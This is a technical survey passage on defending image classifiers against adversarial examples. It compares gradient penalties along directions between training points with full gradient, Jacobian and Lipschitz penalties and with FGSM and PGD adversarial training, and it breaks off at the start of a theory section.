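# Gradient penalties along directions between training points as a defence against adversarial examples, compared with Lipschitz regularisation and adversarial training

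## Adversarial examples, input gradients and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent findings. Security researchers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and Szegedy and others observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers and gave such inputs their name. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which each training step searches for harmful changes to the current inputs and then trains the model on the altered inputs. This search takes a lot of computation. Another family of methods needs less computation and adds a penalty to the training objective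 that is large where the model's error changes quickly with the input. One of these methods applies the penalty only along directions that join one training example to another.

### The threat model

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072.

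The attacker adds a change δ to x. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out the formal conditions. The model must classify x correctly to begin with, x + δ must still be a valid input (no pixel below 0 or above 1), the size of δ must not exceed a number ε, and the model must get x + δ wrong. The number ε is the attack budget. It has a meaning only together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring size, and two norms dominate the literature:

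- the l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ), which is ordinary length;
- the l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, which is the biggest change to any single pixel value.

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, or all the values equally by about 2.3 steps each. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses both budgets for CIFAR-10, the l-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) draws on all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models across these four settings.

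The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or works from a substitute network. A defence's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### How far a small change can raise the loss

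Training minimises a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's scores fit the correct label y less well. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The input gradient, written g below, is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to each input coordinate. For a small change δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

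L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ, where g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

An attacker using the first-order expansion chooses the δ within budget that maximises g · δ. Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately. Coordinate i contributes at most ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker achieves by moving it by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. Summing over coordinates gives a maximum of ε‖g‖₁. Under the l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g · δ by ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along g, so the maximum is ε‖g‖₂.

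Both results are cases of a general rule that the largest first-order rise in loss from an attack of size ε is ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g. The dual norm of a vector is the largest dot product it can have with any vector whose original norm is one. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the rule for all lp norms. To first order, an attack of lp size ε raises the loss by at most ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

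Take a CIFAR-10 image at which every entry of the gradient is 0.01, a small slope by any ordinary standard. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255 the worst change raises the loss by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the model gave the correct class a probability of 90% before the attack, a rise of 0.96 in cross-entropy reduces it to about 34%. A random change could instead add or subtract 8/255 with equal probability, independently for each pixel value. It would have the same l2 length as the worst change, about 1.74, but its effects on the loss would mostly cancel. It would typically move the loss up or down by 0.01 × 1.74 ≈ 0.017, with either direction equally likely, and shift the 90% by less than two percentage points. The worst change moves the loss about 55 times as much as a typical random one. This ratio is the square root of 3,072, the number of pixel values, so it would be higher for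 a larger image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first explained adversarial examples this way. They argued that networks behave almost linearly near their inputs, so many tiny changes, each aligned with the gradient, add up to a large change in the output. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs that their gradient-based attack produced. Training the same kind of network on attacked inputs cut this error to 17.9%, while training it on inputs with random pixel noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed gradient, so a network can learn to tolerate it while its output still changes sharply in the direction an attacker would choose. A defence has to limit the change in the worst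 direction within the budget, and good average performance is little evidence that it does.

The linear approximation at x is accurate very close to x and less so at the edge of a standard perturbation budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using gradient penalties, one-step attacks or iterative attacks, each at a range of strengths. The average size of the input gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of the training method. However, their test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that at larger budgets, successful changes line up less and less with the gradient at the original input, and some even point against it.

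### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, puts the l-infinity calculation directly to use. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the input gradient by backpropagation, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds ε times those signs to the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived this formula as the exact maximiser of the first-order expansion over the l-infinity box. Computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy, and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

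Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient before each. It starts at x or at a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient component, then projects the result by resetting any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. PGD-k takes k such steps. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

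In practice, PGD is weaker than the conjecture implied. Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to remove the need for manual tuning.

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss runs for 100 iterations. The step size begins at 2ε. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
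2. Auto-PGD runs again on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. (Logits are the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities.) This loss divides the gap between the correct class and a chosen wrong class by another gap between scores, so multiplying every score by a constant has no effect on it. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the input over the boundary between two classes, treating the boundary as locally flat, again for nine target classes.
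4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It proposes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight.

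AutoAttack is still the common standard, but it can only show that adversarial examples exist, so the robust accuracy it reports is an upper bound on the true figure. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and the procedure gives no way to tell which. They also object to testing at a single budget ε. When they varied ε on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Small differences between two defences at one value of ε therefore deserve little weight.

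### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as

minimise over θ: the average over the data of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ within the budget,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network sees the attacked inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice each training step runs a few steps of PGD, updates the weights on the result, and discards the altered inputs. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. Every one of them requires another pass forward and back through the network, which is where the expense comes from.

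Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step would remove most of that computation, but training this way fails at large perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that the resulting networks fit the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and have no robustness against PGD. Any defence that saves computation by relying only on the slope at the training point runs a similar risk.

Adversarial training offers no proof of robustness, even with a strong inner attack. Brau and colleagues observe that PGD only approximates the maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and researchers can measure the resulting robustness only with known attacks.

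### Bounding the slope

The input gradient describes one number, the loss. The Jacobian describes the whole output: it is the matrix of derivatives of all the class scores with respect to all the input coordinates, with one row per class. The chain rule connects the two. For the cross-entropy loss,

g = Jᵀ(p − e),

where J is the Jacobian of the raw scores, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

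Both objects describe a single point. A Lipschitz constant makes a claim about whole regions. For a score function f it is the smallest number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs (the global constant), or for every x′ within some distance of a given x (the local constant). With l2 norms and a differentiable f, the global constant equals the greatest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector at any input.

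If the vector of scores has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most K, changing the input x by l2 length ε moves that vector by at most Kε, and the difference between any two scores by at most √2 · Kε. The prediction therefore cannot change while ε is smaller than m/(√2 · K), where m is the margin at x, meaning the winning score minus the runner-up. With K = 1, a margin of 0.71 rules out every attack of l2 size 0.5. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes of l2 length up to 1.74, so guaranteeing the prediction with this bound requires a margin of about 2.46.

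The Lipschitz constant K is hard to determine. Brau and colleagues note that ordinary feed-forward networks all have a finite K, and that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on it, but this bound is usually too large to give a useful guarantee. Some designers instead build networks with a small, known constant, which lets them certify robustness. A gradient penalty provides no such certificate, because it reduces the slope at the points where training evaluates it, and a function can be flat at x but steep a short distance away.

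### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradients become uninformative, so attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this geometrically: the local gradient no longer lines up usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. It also lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

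The formula for g above shows how easily this happens. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes neither its predictions nor its adversarial examples. But on correctly classified inputs, it makes p almost exactly equal to e, so p − e and the input gradient vanish, however steep the Jacobian is. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this condition, with almost every gradient entry equal to zero. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again. The model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. For another model, the two figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

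Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masking of some kind. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Their paper lists symptoms that should raise suspicion:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks;
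- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one still leaves some inputs correctly classified.

Adversarial training with PGD showed none of these symptoms.

A defence that makes input gradients small needs to be checked for gradient masking, because small gradients are both its goal and a symptom of masking. Serban (2020) warns in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that minimising gradients during training can create a false sense of security. A small input gradient may mean that the loss is flat across the whole perturbation budget, but it may also mean that the network has grown very confident or that the flat region ends just beyond the training point. PGD on the cross-entropy loss can fail to find an adversarial example in all three cases, so its failure alone is weak evidence that such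 a defence works. Results from AutoAttack, or from attacks that use no gradients, are stronger evidence.

The argument for trying a gradient penalty comes from the first-order expansion of the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs amounts to adding ε/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient to the ordinary loss. Computing this penalty requires a gradient but no search for an attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can match the robust accuracy of PGD training with less computation, because standard values of ε are large enough for the expansion to fail. The outcome is even less clear for a penalty that acts only along the directions between training points, because an attacker can choose any other direction.

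## How the penalties are defined and computed, and how many passes each needs

Gradient penalties differ in which slope they measure, at which inputs, and along which directions. The compute they need differs less than you would expect from their formulas, because training with any of them requires differentiating a derivative.

### The full gradient penalty

The full gradient penalty measures the whole input gradient g at every training point. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, write the objective as

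the average over training examples of L(x, y) + (λ/2)‖g‖_q²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm (l1 for l-infinity attacks, l2 for l2 attacks).

Under a hard budget ε, the first-order rise in loss is ε‖g‖_q, where the gradient norm is not squared. The squared norm appears if the attacker can make a change δ of any size, but ‖δ‖²/(2c) is subtracted from the gain. A change of size r in the best direction then has a net gain of r‖g‖_q − r²/(2c), which is largest at r = c‖g‖_q, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖_q². Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty this way, with a correction for curvature. In practice, squaring concentrates the penalty on the examples where the loss is steepest.

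Gradient penalties predate adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced the squared l2 version in 1991 to help networks generalise, and Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, list several later rediscoveries, including their own.

### Differentiating a derivative

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the network's weights θ. Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with entries ∂²L/∂xₛ∂θⱼ. It has one row per input coordinate and one column per weight. The chain rule gives

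∇_θ ½‖g‖₂² = Mᵀg.

For a CIFAR-10 network with ten million weights, M has about 31 billion entries. But training requires only the product of M with one vector, and two common methods compute that product without building M.

Drucker and LeCun's method is double backpropagation. A forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes g. The operations in the backward pass are also differentiable functions of the weights, so the software can treat them as extra layers, compute the penalty at the end, and backpropagate through both passes. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) derives the rules for any penalty that depends on Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and v is a vector that may also depend on them. Etmann also notes that in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged,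 the slope changes abruptly when a unit switches on or off, so the penalty jumps as the weights change. He argues that training on batches makes these jumps harmless in practice.

The other method, finite differences, rests on a fact about directions. Consider a penalty on the slope along one fixed unit vector u, namely ½(g · u)². Its parameter gradient is (g · u)Mᵀu. Now set u equal to g/‖g‖₂ at the current weights and treat it as a constant. Then g · u = ‖g‖₂, and

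(g · u)Mᵀu = ‖g‖₂ · Mᵀg/‖g‖₂ = Mᵀg,

which is exactly the parameter gradient of the full penalty. It may seem wrong to ignore that u turns when the weights change. But a unit vector can only turn at right angles to itself, and u points along g, so the turning has no first-order effect on g · u. The same argument works for the l1 norm, because ‖g‖₁ = g · sign(g) and the signs stay constant until an entry of g crosses zero.

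So each update of the full penalty is also an update of a directional penalty along the current steepest direction. A data-direction penalty takes its direction from the training set instead, which saves at most the pass that finds g.

With the direction fixed, a difference quotient can replace the slope. Finlay and Oberman use

‖g‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hu) − L(x))/h)²

with h = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and tell the software not to differentiate through u. For l-infinity attacks they set u = sign(g)/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The quotient then approximates ‖g‖₁²/d, and λ can absorb the constant. They found this about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

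Unlike the exact derivative at x, the difference quotient also depends on how the loss curves between x and x + hu, so minimising it discourages curvature over that distance. The effect is short-range, since an l2 budget of 0.5 is fifty times as long as a step of 0.01.

DataGrad, the method Ororbia, Kifer and Giles introduce in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), applies the finite difference to the parameter gradient instead of the loss. For any vector w, the product Mᵀw is the rate at which the parameter gradient changes as the input moves along w.

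1. Run one forward and one backward pass at x. The backward pass gives both the parameter gradient ∇_θL(x) and the input gradient g.
2. Differentiate the penalty with respect to g. The result w is 2g for the squared l2 norm and sign(g) for the l1 norm.
3. Form a shifted input x̂ = x + φw, where φ is a small constant.
4. Run a forward and a backward pass at x̂ to get ∇_θL(x̂).
5. Estimate the penalty's parameter gradient as (∇_θL(x̂) − ∇_θL(x))/φ, multiply it by λ, and add it to the ordinary gradient.

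The combined update follows the vector

(1 − λ/φ)∇_θL(x) + (λ/φ)∇_θL(x̂).

With the l1 penalty, x̂ = x + φ · sign(g), which is the FGSM example with budget φ. Setting λ = φ/2 gives equal weight to the clean and the attacked input, so computing the full l1 penalty this way takes exactly the same operations as FGSM training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed the same link starting from this kind of training, which adds ε/2 times the dual norm to the loss. In this form, the full penalty therefore cannot take less compute than single-step adversarial training.

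### Penalties on the Jacobian and on curvature

Because g = Jᵀ(p − e), the full gradient penalty shrinks as the predicted probabilities p approach the correct label e, even if the class scores have not become less steep. Varga and colleagues observed this during training and found that penalties on the raw scores needed less careful tuning of λ.

The Jacobian penalty avoids the problem by penalising ‖J‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of J. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Etmann's rules reduce the computation by up to a third for some activation functions, but the computation still grows in proportion to the number of classes.

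Random projections remove that growth. Let C be the number of classes and draw a vector r uniformly from the unit sphere in C dimensions. The dot product of r with the scores is a single number, so one backward pass gives its input gradient, Jᵀr. Since the average of rrᵀ is the identity matrix divided by C,

‖J‖_F² = C · (the average of ‖Jᵀr‖₂² over r).

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, expect the error of this estimate to be inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the number of projections and the batch size. On MNIST, with batches of 100 images and one projection per image, they obtained nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as with the exact penalty.

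A random projection of this kind combines the class scores and gives the slope of that combination with respect to every pixel. The product Jv, where v is a data direction, gives the change in each class score separately, but only along one line in input space.

Two other penalties are close relatives. The cross-Lipschitz penalty sums the squared differences between the rows of J, since a prediction depends only on the gaps between scores. The curvature penalty targets the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which describes how fast g changes as the input moves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, show how closely they agree for ReLU networks with two classes. Let ν be the length of the difference between the two rows of J, and p the probability that the network assigns to the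 correct class. Leaving out λ, the penalties are:

| Penalty | Formula | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient (squared l2) | (1 − p)²ν² | 0.01ν² | 0.0001ν² |
| Curvature | p(1 − p)ν² | 0.09ν² | 0.0099ν² |
| Cross-Lipschitz | ν²/2 | 0.5ν² | 0.5ν² |
| Jacobian | ‖J‖_F² | at least 0.5ν² | at least 0.5ν² |

All four penalties limit the same slope, but the full gradient penalty nearly disappears on examples that the network already classifies confidently. Guo and colleagues prove that the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties lead to the same solution if training adjusts only the final layer. For more than two classes they have bounds rather than closed forms, although the two penalties still performed similarly in their experiments. The curvature formula holds inside a region where the ReLU network is linear, so it omits the kinks between regions, and an attack of ordinary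 size may cross many of them.

### Using the line between two training examples

Take a training input x with label y, and another training input x′ as its partner. The data direction is v = (x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂. A point on the segment between them is z = x + t(x′ − x), with t between 0 and 1. At least three different penalties fit the phrase "a gradient penalty along directions between training points":

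- the point-slope penalty, (∇ₓL(x, y) · v)², measures the slope along v at the training point;
- the segment-slope penalty, (∇ₓL(z, y) · v)², measures the slope along v at a random point on the segment;
- the segment-norm penalty, ‖∇ₓL(z, y)‖₂², measures the whole gradient at a random point on the segment.

The point-slope and segment-slope penalties are data-direction penalties, which restrain the slope of the loss only along v. A network could reduce both to zero while its loss rose steeply at right angles to v. The segment-norm penalty uses the line only to choose where to measure, and it restrains the slope in every direction at that point.

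The point-slope penalty has the same form as tangent propagation, which Simard and others introduced in 1991. As Varga and colleagues describe it, tangent propagation controls a network's response only along directions that the designer selects, such as the change in pixel values under a tiny rotation. A flat response is justified there because a slightly rotated digit keeps its label. Moving towards another training image may change the label, but a very small step almost never changes what the image shows, so it is still reasonable to penalise the slope of the loss in that direction.

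If x shows a cat and x′ a dog, a segment-slope penalty that keeps the label "cat" along the whole segment favours a network that classifies the dog as a cat. Training can avoid this by pairing only images of the same class, penalising the slope of the model's outputs instead of the loss, or blending the two labels in the same proportion as the images, as mixup does.

The best-known segment-norm penalty comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images and a second network to tell them from real ones. In the Wasserstein version, or WGAN, the second network is called a critic, and it should have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, encourage this with the penalty

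λ(‖∇D(z)‖₂ − 1)²,

where D is the critic's output, λ = 10, and z is a random point between a real image and a generated one. The target slope is 1, whereas a robustness penalty aims at 0. Gulrajani and colleagues chose it because an ideal critic has a gradient of length 1 along the lines that join optimally matched real and generated images. They note that their proof needs only the directional derivative along the line, yet their penalty acts on the whole gradient.

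*Primal-Dual Wasserstein GAN* (2018) replaces the WGAN penalty's random pairs with approximately optimal ones and penalises the gradient's direction as well as its length, because the direction between a matched pair carries information that a random pair's does not. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) argues that the WGAN penalty takes effect only at the sampled points and leaves much of the input space unexamined. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) still uses the penalty, applying it to a new GAN objective. The WGAN penalty's success in stabilising GANs is no evidence that a data-direction penalty protects a classifier, because the WGAN penalty acts on a different network, aims at a different slope and restrains the whole gradient.

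### The average over partners

Averaging the point-slope penalty over all possible partners shows which directions it protects. Keep x fixed and draw x′ from training data with mean m and covariance matrix S. For the moment, leave x′ − x at its natural length. The squared slope is

(g · (x′ − x))² = gᵀ(x′ − x)(x′ − x)ᵀg.

Write x′ − x as (x′ − m) + (m − x) and multiply out the product in the middle. The term (x′ − m)(x′ − m)ᵀ averages to S, by the definition of covariance. The two cross terms average to zero, because x′ − m does. The term (m − x)(m − x)ᵀ does not depend on x′. The average is therefore

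gᵀ(S + (m − x)(m − x)ᵀ)g = gᵀSg + (g · (m − x))².

The penalty gᵀSg weights each direction by the variance of the data along it. Suppose two-dimensional data have a standard deviation of 1 on the horizontal axis and 0.01 on the vertical, and x is at the mean with input gradient g = (0.1, 10). The full penalty is ‖g‖₂² = 100.01, almost all of it from the vertical slope. The averaged data-direction penalty is 1 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.02, half from each axis. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.1 can still raise the loss by about 1 by moving vertically. If the data do not vary along some direction, the penalty does not limit the slope there.

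Weighting by S would be right for an attacker whose perturbation δ had to satisfy δᵀS⁻¹δ ≤ ε². This budget allows large changes in directions where the data vary a lot and only tiny ones where they vary little. The worst first-order rise in loss would be ε√(gᵀSg), so gᵀSg would take the place of ‖g‖₂², which applies under an l2 budget. The standard l2 and l-infinity budgets do not depend on how the data vary.

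Random directions are a useful comparison, because without them we could not tell whether the data directions themselves had helped. Varga and colleagues use the same averaging step for their random projections, where the covariance is the identity matrix and the weighting disappears. In input space, a directional penalty along random noise with equal variance in every coordinate therefore averages to a multiple of the full penalty ‖g‖₂². It takes as much computation per step as a data-direction penalty, although a single draw gives a noisy estimate.

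*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) also uses a covariance-weighted gradient penalty, but takes the covariance from adversarial perturbations. Its algorithm attacks each batch, keeps a running average of the covariance of the resulting changes, and rescales that matrix so that its average diagonal entry matches that of the data covariance. The penalty therefore gives more weight to directions that the attacks have used. Generating the attacks takes extra passes, which loses part of the saving in computation, but the algorithm need not update the covariance at every step once the estimate is good.

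The choice of which partners to allow changes the identity. If two classes are equally common and have means m₁ and m₂, then S contains the term ¼(m₁ − m₂)(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ, so the penalty discourages changes in a classifier's scores along the direction between the class means, where they usually need to change. Drawing partners only from x's own class replaces m and S with that class's mean and covariance, which removes the term.

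The other choice is whether to scale directions to length one. Scaling divides each partner's contribution by its squared distance from x, so distant partners no longer dominate, but the identity is no longer exact. If all partners were at the same distance D, the scaled average would be the expression above divided by D². Neither choice gives any weight to directions in which no two training inputs differ.

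### Why fixed endpoints favour a straight line

A slope penalty on a whole segment has a different ideal solution from one at a single point. Let q(t) be the model's output at x + t(x′ − x), and suppose that training has fixed the endpoints at q(0) = a and q(1) = b. Any smooth path between them has the form

q(t) = a + t(b − a) + r(t), with r(0) = r(1) = 0.

Its derivative is b − a + r′(t). The average squared slope over the segment is

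∫‖q′(t)‖² dt = ‖b − a‖² + 2(b − a) · ∫r′(t) dt + ∫‖r′(t)‖² dt.

The middle term is zero, because the integral of r′ is r(1) − r(0) = 0. Only the last term depends on the shape of the path, and it is smallest when r′ is zero everywhere. Then r is zero too, and the output changes linearly from a to b. Scaling the direction to length one divides every term by ‖x′ − x‖² and leaves the solution unchanged. Mixup trains towards a similar straight line using blended labels instead of a gradient penalty.

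A rough calculation shows that the slope of that line is gentle. If each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image had a standard deviation of 0.25, two random images would typically lie about √(2 × 3,072 × 0.0625) ≈ 19.6 apart in l2 distance. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could cover about a fortieth of that distance. If the predictions at both ends were certain and correct, the predicted probability of the original class would fall from 1 to about 0.97, far too little to change the prediction. Small perturbations along a straight segment are therefore very safe, but the derivation does not constrain the output just beside the segment, where the model can change as steeply as before.

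It also depends on the model's outputs at the endpoints staying fixed. In training, these outputs change with the weights, and the penalty alone would be minimised by a model that gives the same output everywhere. The classification loss has to keep the endpoint outputs apart, and λ sets the trade-off between that loss and the penalty.

### An algorithm for the data-direction penalty

The point-slope penalty needs only a small change to an ordinary training loop. The version below takes each point's partner from the same batch and estimates the slope by finite differences.

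```
for each batch (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_n, y_n):
    shuffle the batch to give each x_i a partner x'_i different from x_i
    for each i:
        v_i = (x'_i - x_i) / ||x'_i - x_i||_2
        a_i = L(x_i, y_i)
        b_i = L(x_i + h * v_i, y_i)
        s_i = (b_i - a_i) / h
    objective = average over i of  a_i + (lambda / 2) * s_i^2
    update the weights using the gradient of the objective
```

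Replacing v_i with g_i/‖g_i‖₂, treated as a constant, turns this into Finlay and Oberman's full penalty. For a segment-slope penalty, the program draws a random t_i, sets z_i = x_i + t_i(x′_i − x_i), and computes s_i from the losses at z_i and z_i + h · v_i, using one of the label modifications described above. It still computes the classification loss a_i at x_i.

Squaring penalises a fall in loss along v_i as much as an equal rise. This is appropriate near x_i, since an attacker can step along −v_i as easily as along v_i.

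Batch normalisation rescales each activation using the average and spread of the current batch, so each output depends on the whole batch. Gulrajani and colleagues left it out of their critics for this reason, since their penalty treats every input separately. In the loop above, a difference in batch statistics between the computations of a_i and b_i would appear in s_i as a false slope, and dividing by a small h would magnify it.

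### Counting passes

Backpropagation takes at most a small constant multiple of the compute needed for a forward pass, a result known as the cheap gradient principle. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) uses this result to express training compute in units of one forward pass, and notes that the exact constant depends on the hardware.

Counting the matrix products in each layer gives a finer measure of computation than counting passes. In a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the forward pass computes Wa. The backward pass multiplies the incoming error signal by Wᵀ to send it to the layer below and, if training needs the weight gradient, also by aᵀ. These three products take about the same amount of arithmetic. A standard training step therefore requires three products per layer, while finding only the input gradient requires two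 because it needs no weight gradients.

The table applies this count to each method. It ignores cheap operations, such as taking signs, and small savings in the first layer.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Products per layer | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| FGSM training, attacked inputs only | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.7 |
| FGSM training, clean and attacked inputs | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |
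| PGD-k training, attacked inputs only | k + 1 | k + 1 | 2k + 3 | (2k + 3)/3 |
| PGD-7 training, attacked inputs only | 8 | 8 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Full penalty, double backpropagation | 1 | 1, plus a reverse pass through both | 6 | 2.0 |
| Full penalty, DataGrad | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Full penalty, Finlay and Oberman | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Point-slope penalty | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Segment-slope penalty | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |
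| Segment-norm penalty | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |

Finlay and Oberman describe their method as two passes of backpropagation. The table lists three because their final pass covers both x and x + hu. Their measured training times fit the estimates fairly well: PGD-7 training took 5.3 to 5.9 times as long as standard training, and training with the full penalty took about 2.5 times as long. The segment penalties need more computation because they measure the slope at points away from x, and the classification loss still needs its own forward and backward pass at x.

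The point-slope penalty needs one fewer backward pass than Finlay and Oberman's version of the full penalty, because it does not have to find g. It saves no passes compared with DataGrad, which gets g from the same backward pass that supplies the ordinary parameter gradient. Data directions may still shorten the training time, although they do not reduce the arithmetic. The losses at x and x + hv do not depend on each other, so a processor with spare capacity can compute them together, whereas DataGrad has to finish a backward pass before it can place its second input.

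The point-slope penalty needs six products per layer, fewer than multi-step adversarial training. PGD-2 needs seven and PGD-7 needs 17, or about 2.8 times as much work as the penalty. The penalty saves no work over single-step training, since FGSM needs five products if the network trains only on attacked inputs and six if it also trains on clean ones. The argument for using data directions instead of FGSM must therefore be that they give better robustness. That remains possible because Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training fails at large perturbation budgets. However, like FGSM, the point-slope penalty relies on the slope close to the training point, and it measures that slope in a direction that the attacker need not use.

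Applying the penalty to only part of each batch would reduce the computation. With a quarter of the examples, training with the point-slope penalty would take 3.75 products per layer, 1.25 times as many as standard training. FGSM training and the full penalty can use the same shortcut, so it doesn't change how the methods compare.

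## Theory: whether attacks use the directions in which data vary

Most of the theory, and the one direct measurement of attack directions, suggest that attacks mainly use directions other than those between training examples. This matters because the data-direction penalty needs as much computation as single-step adversarial training, so any advantage has to come from its choice of directions. If successful attacks moved inputs along the lines that join training examples, flattening the loss along those lines would block them. A classifier has to change its output along those lines, which is some reason to expect attacks to use them.

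### How steep a classifier has to be

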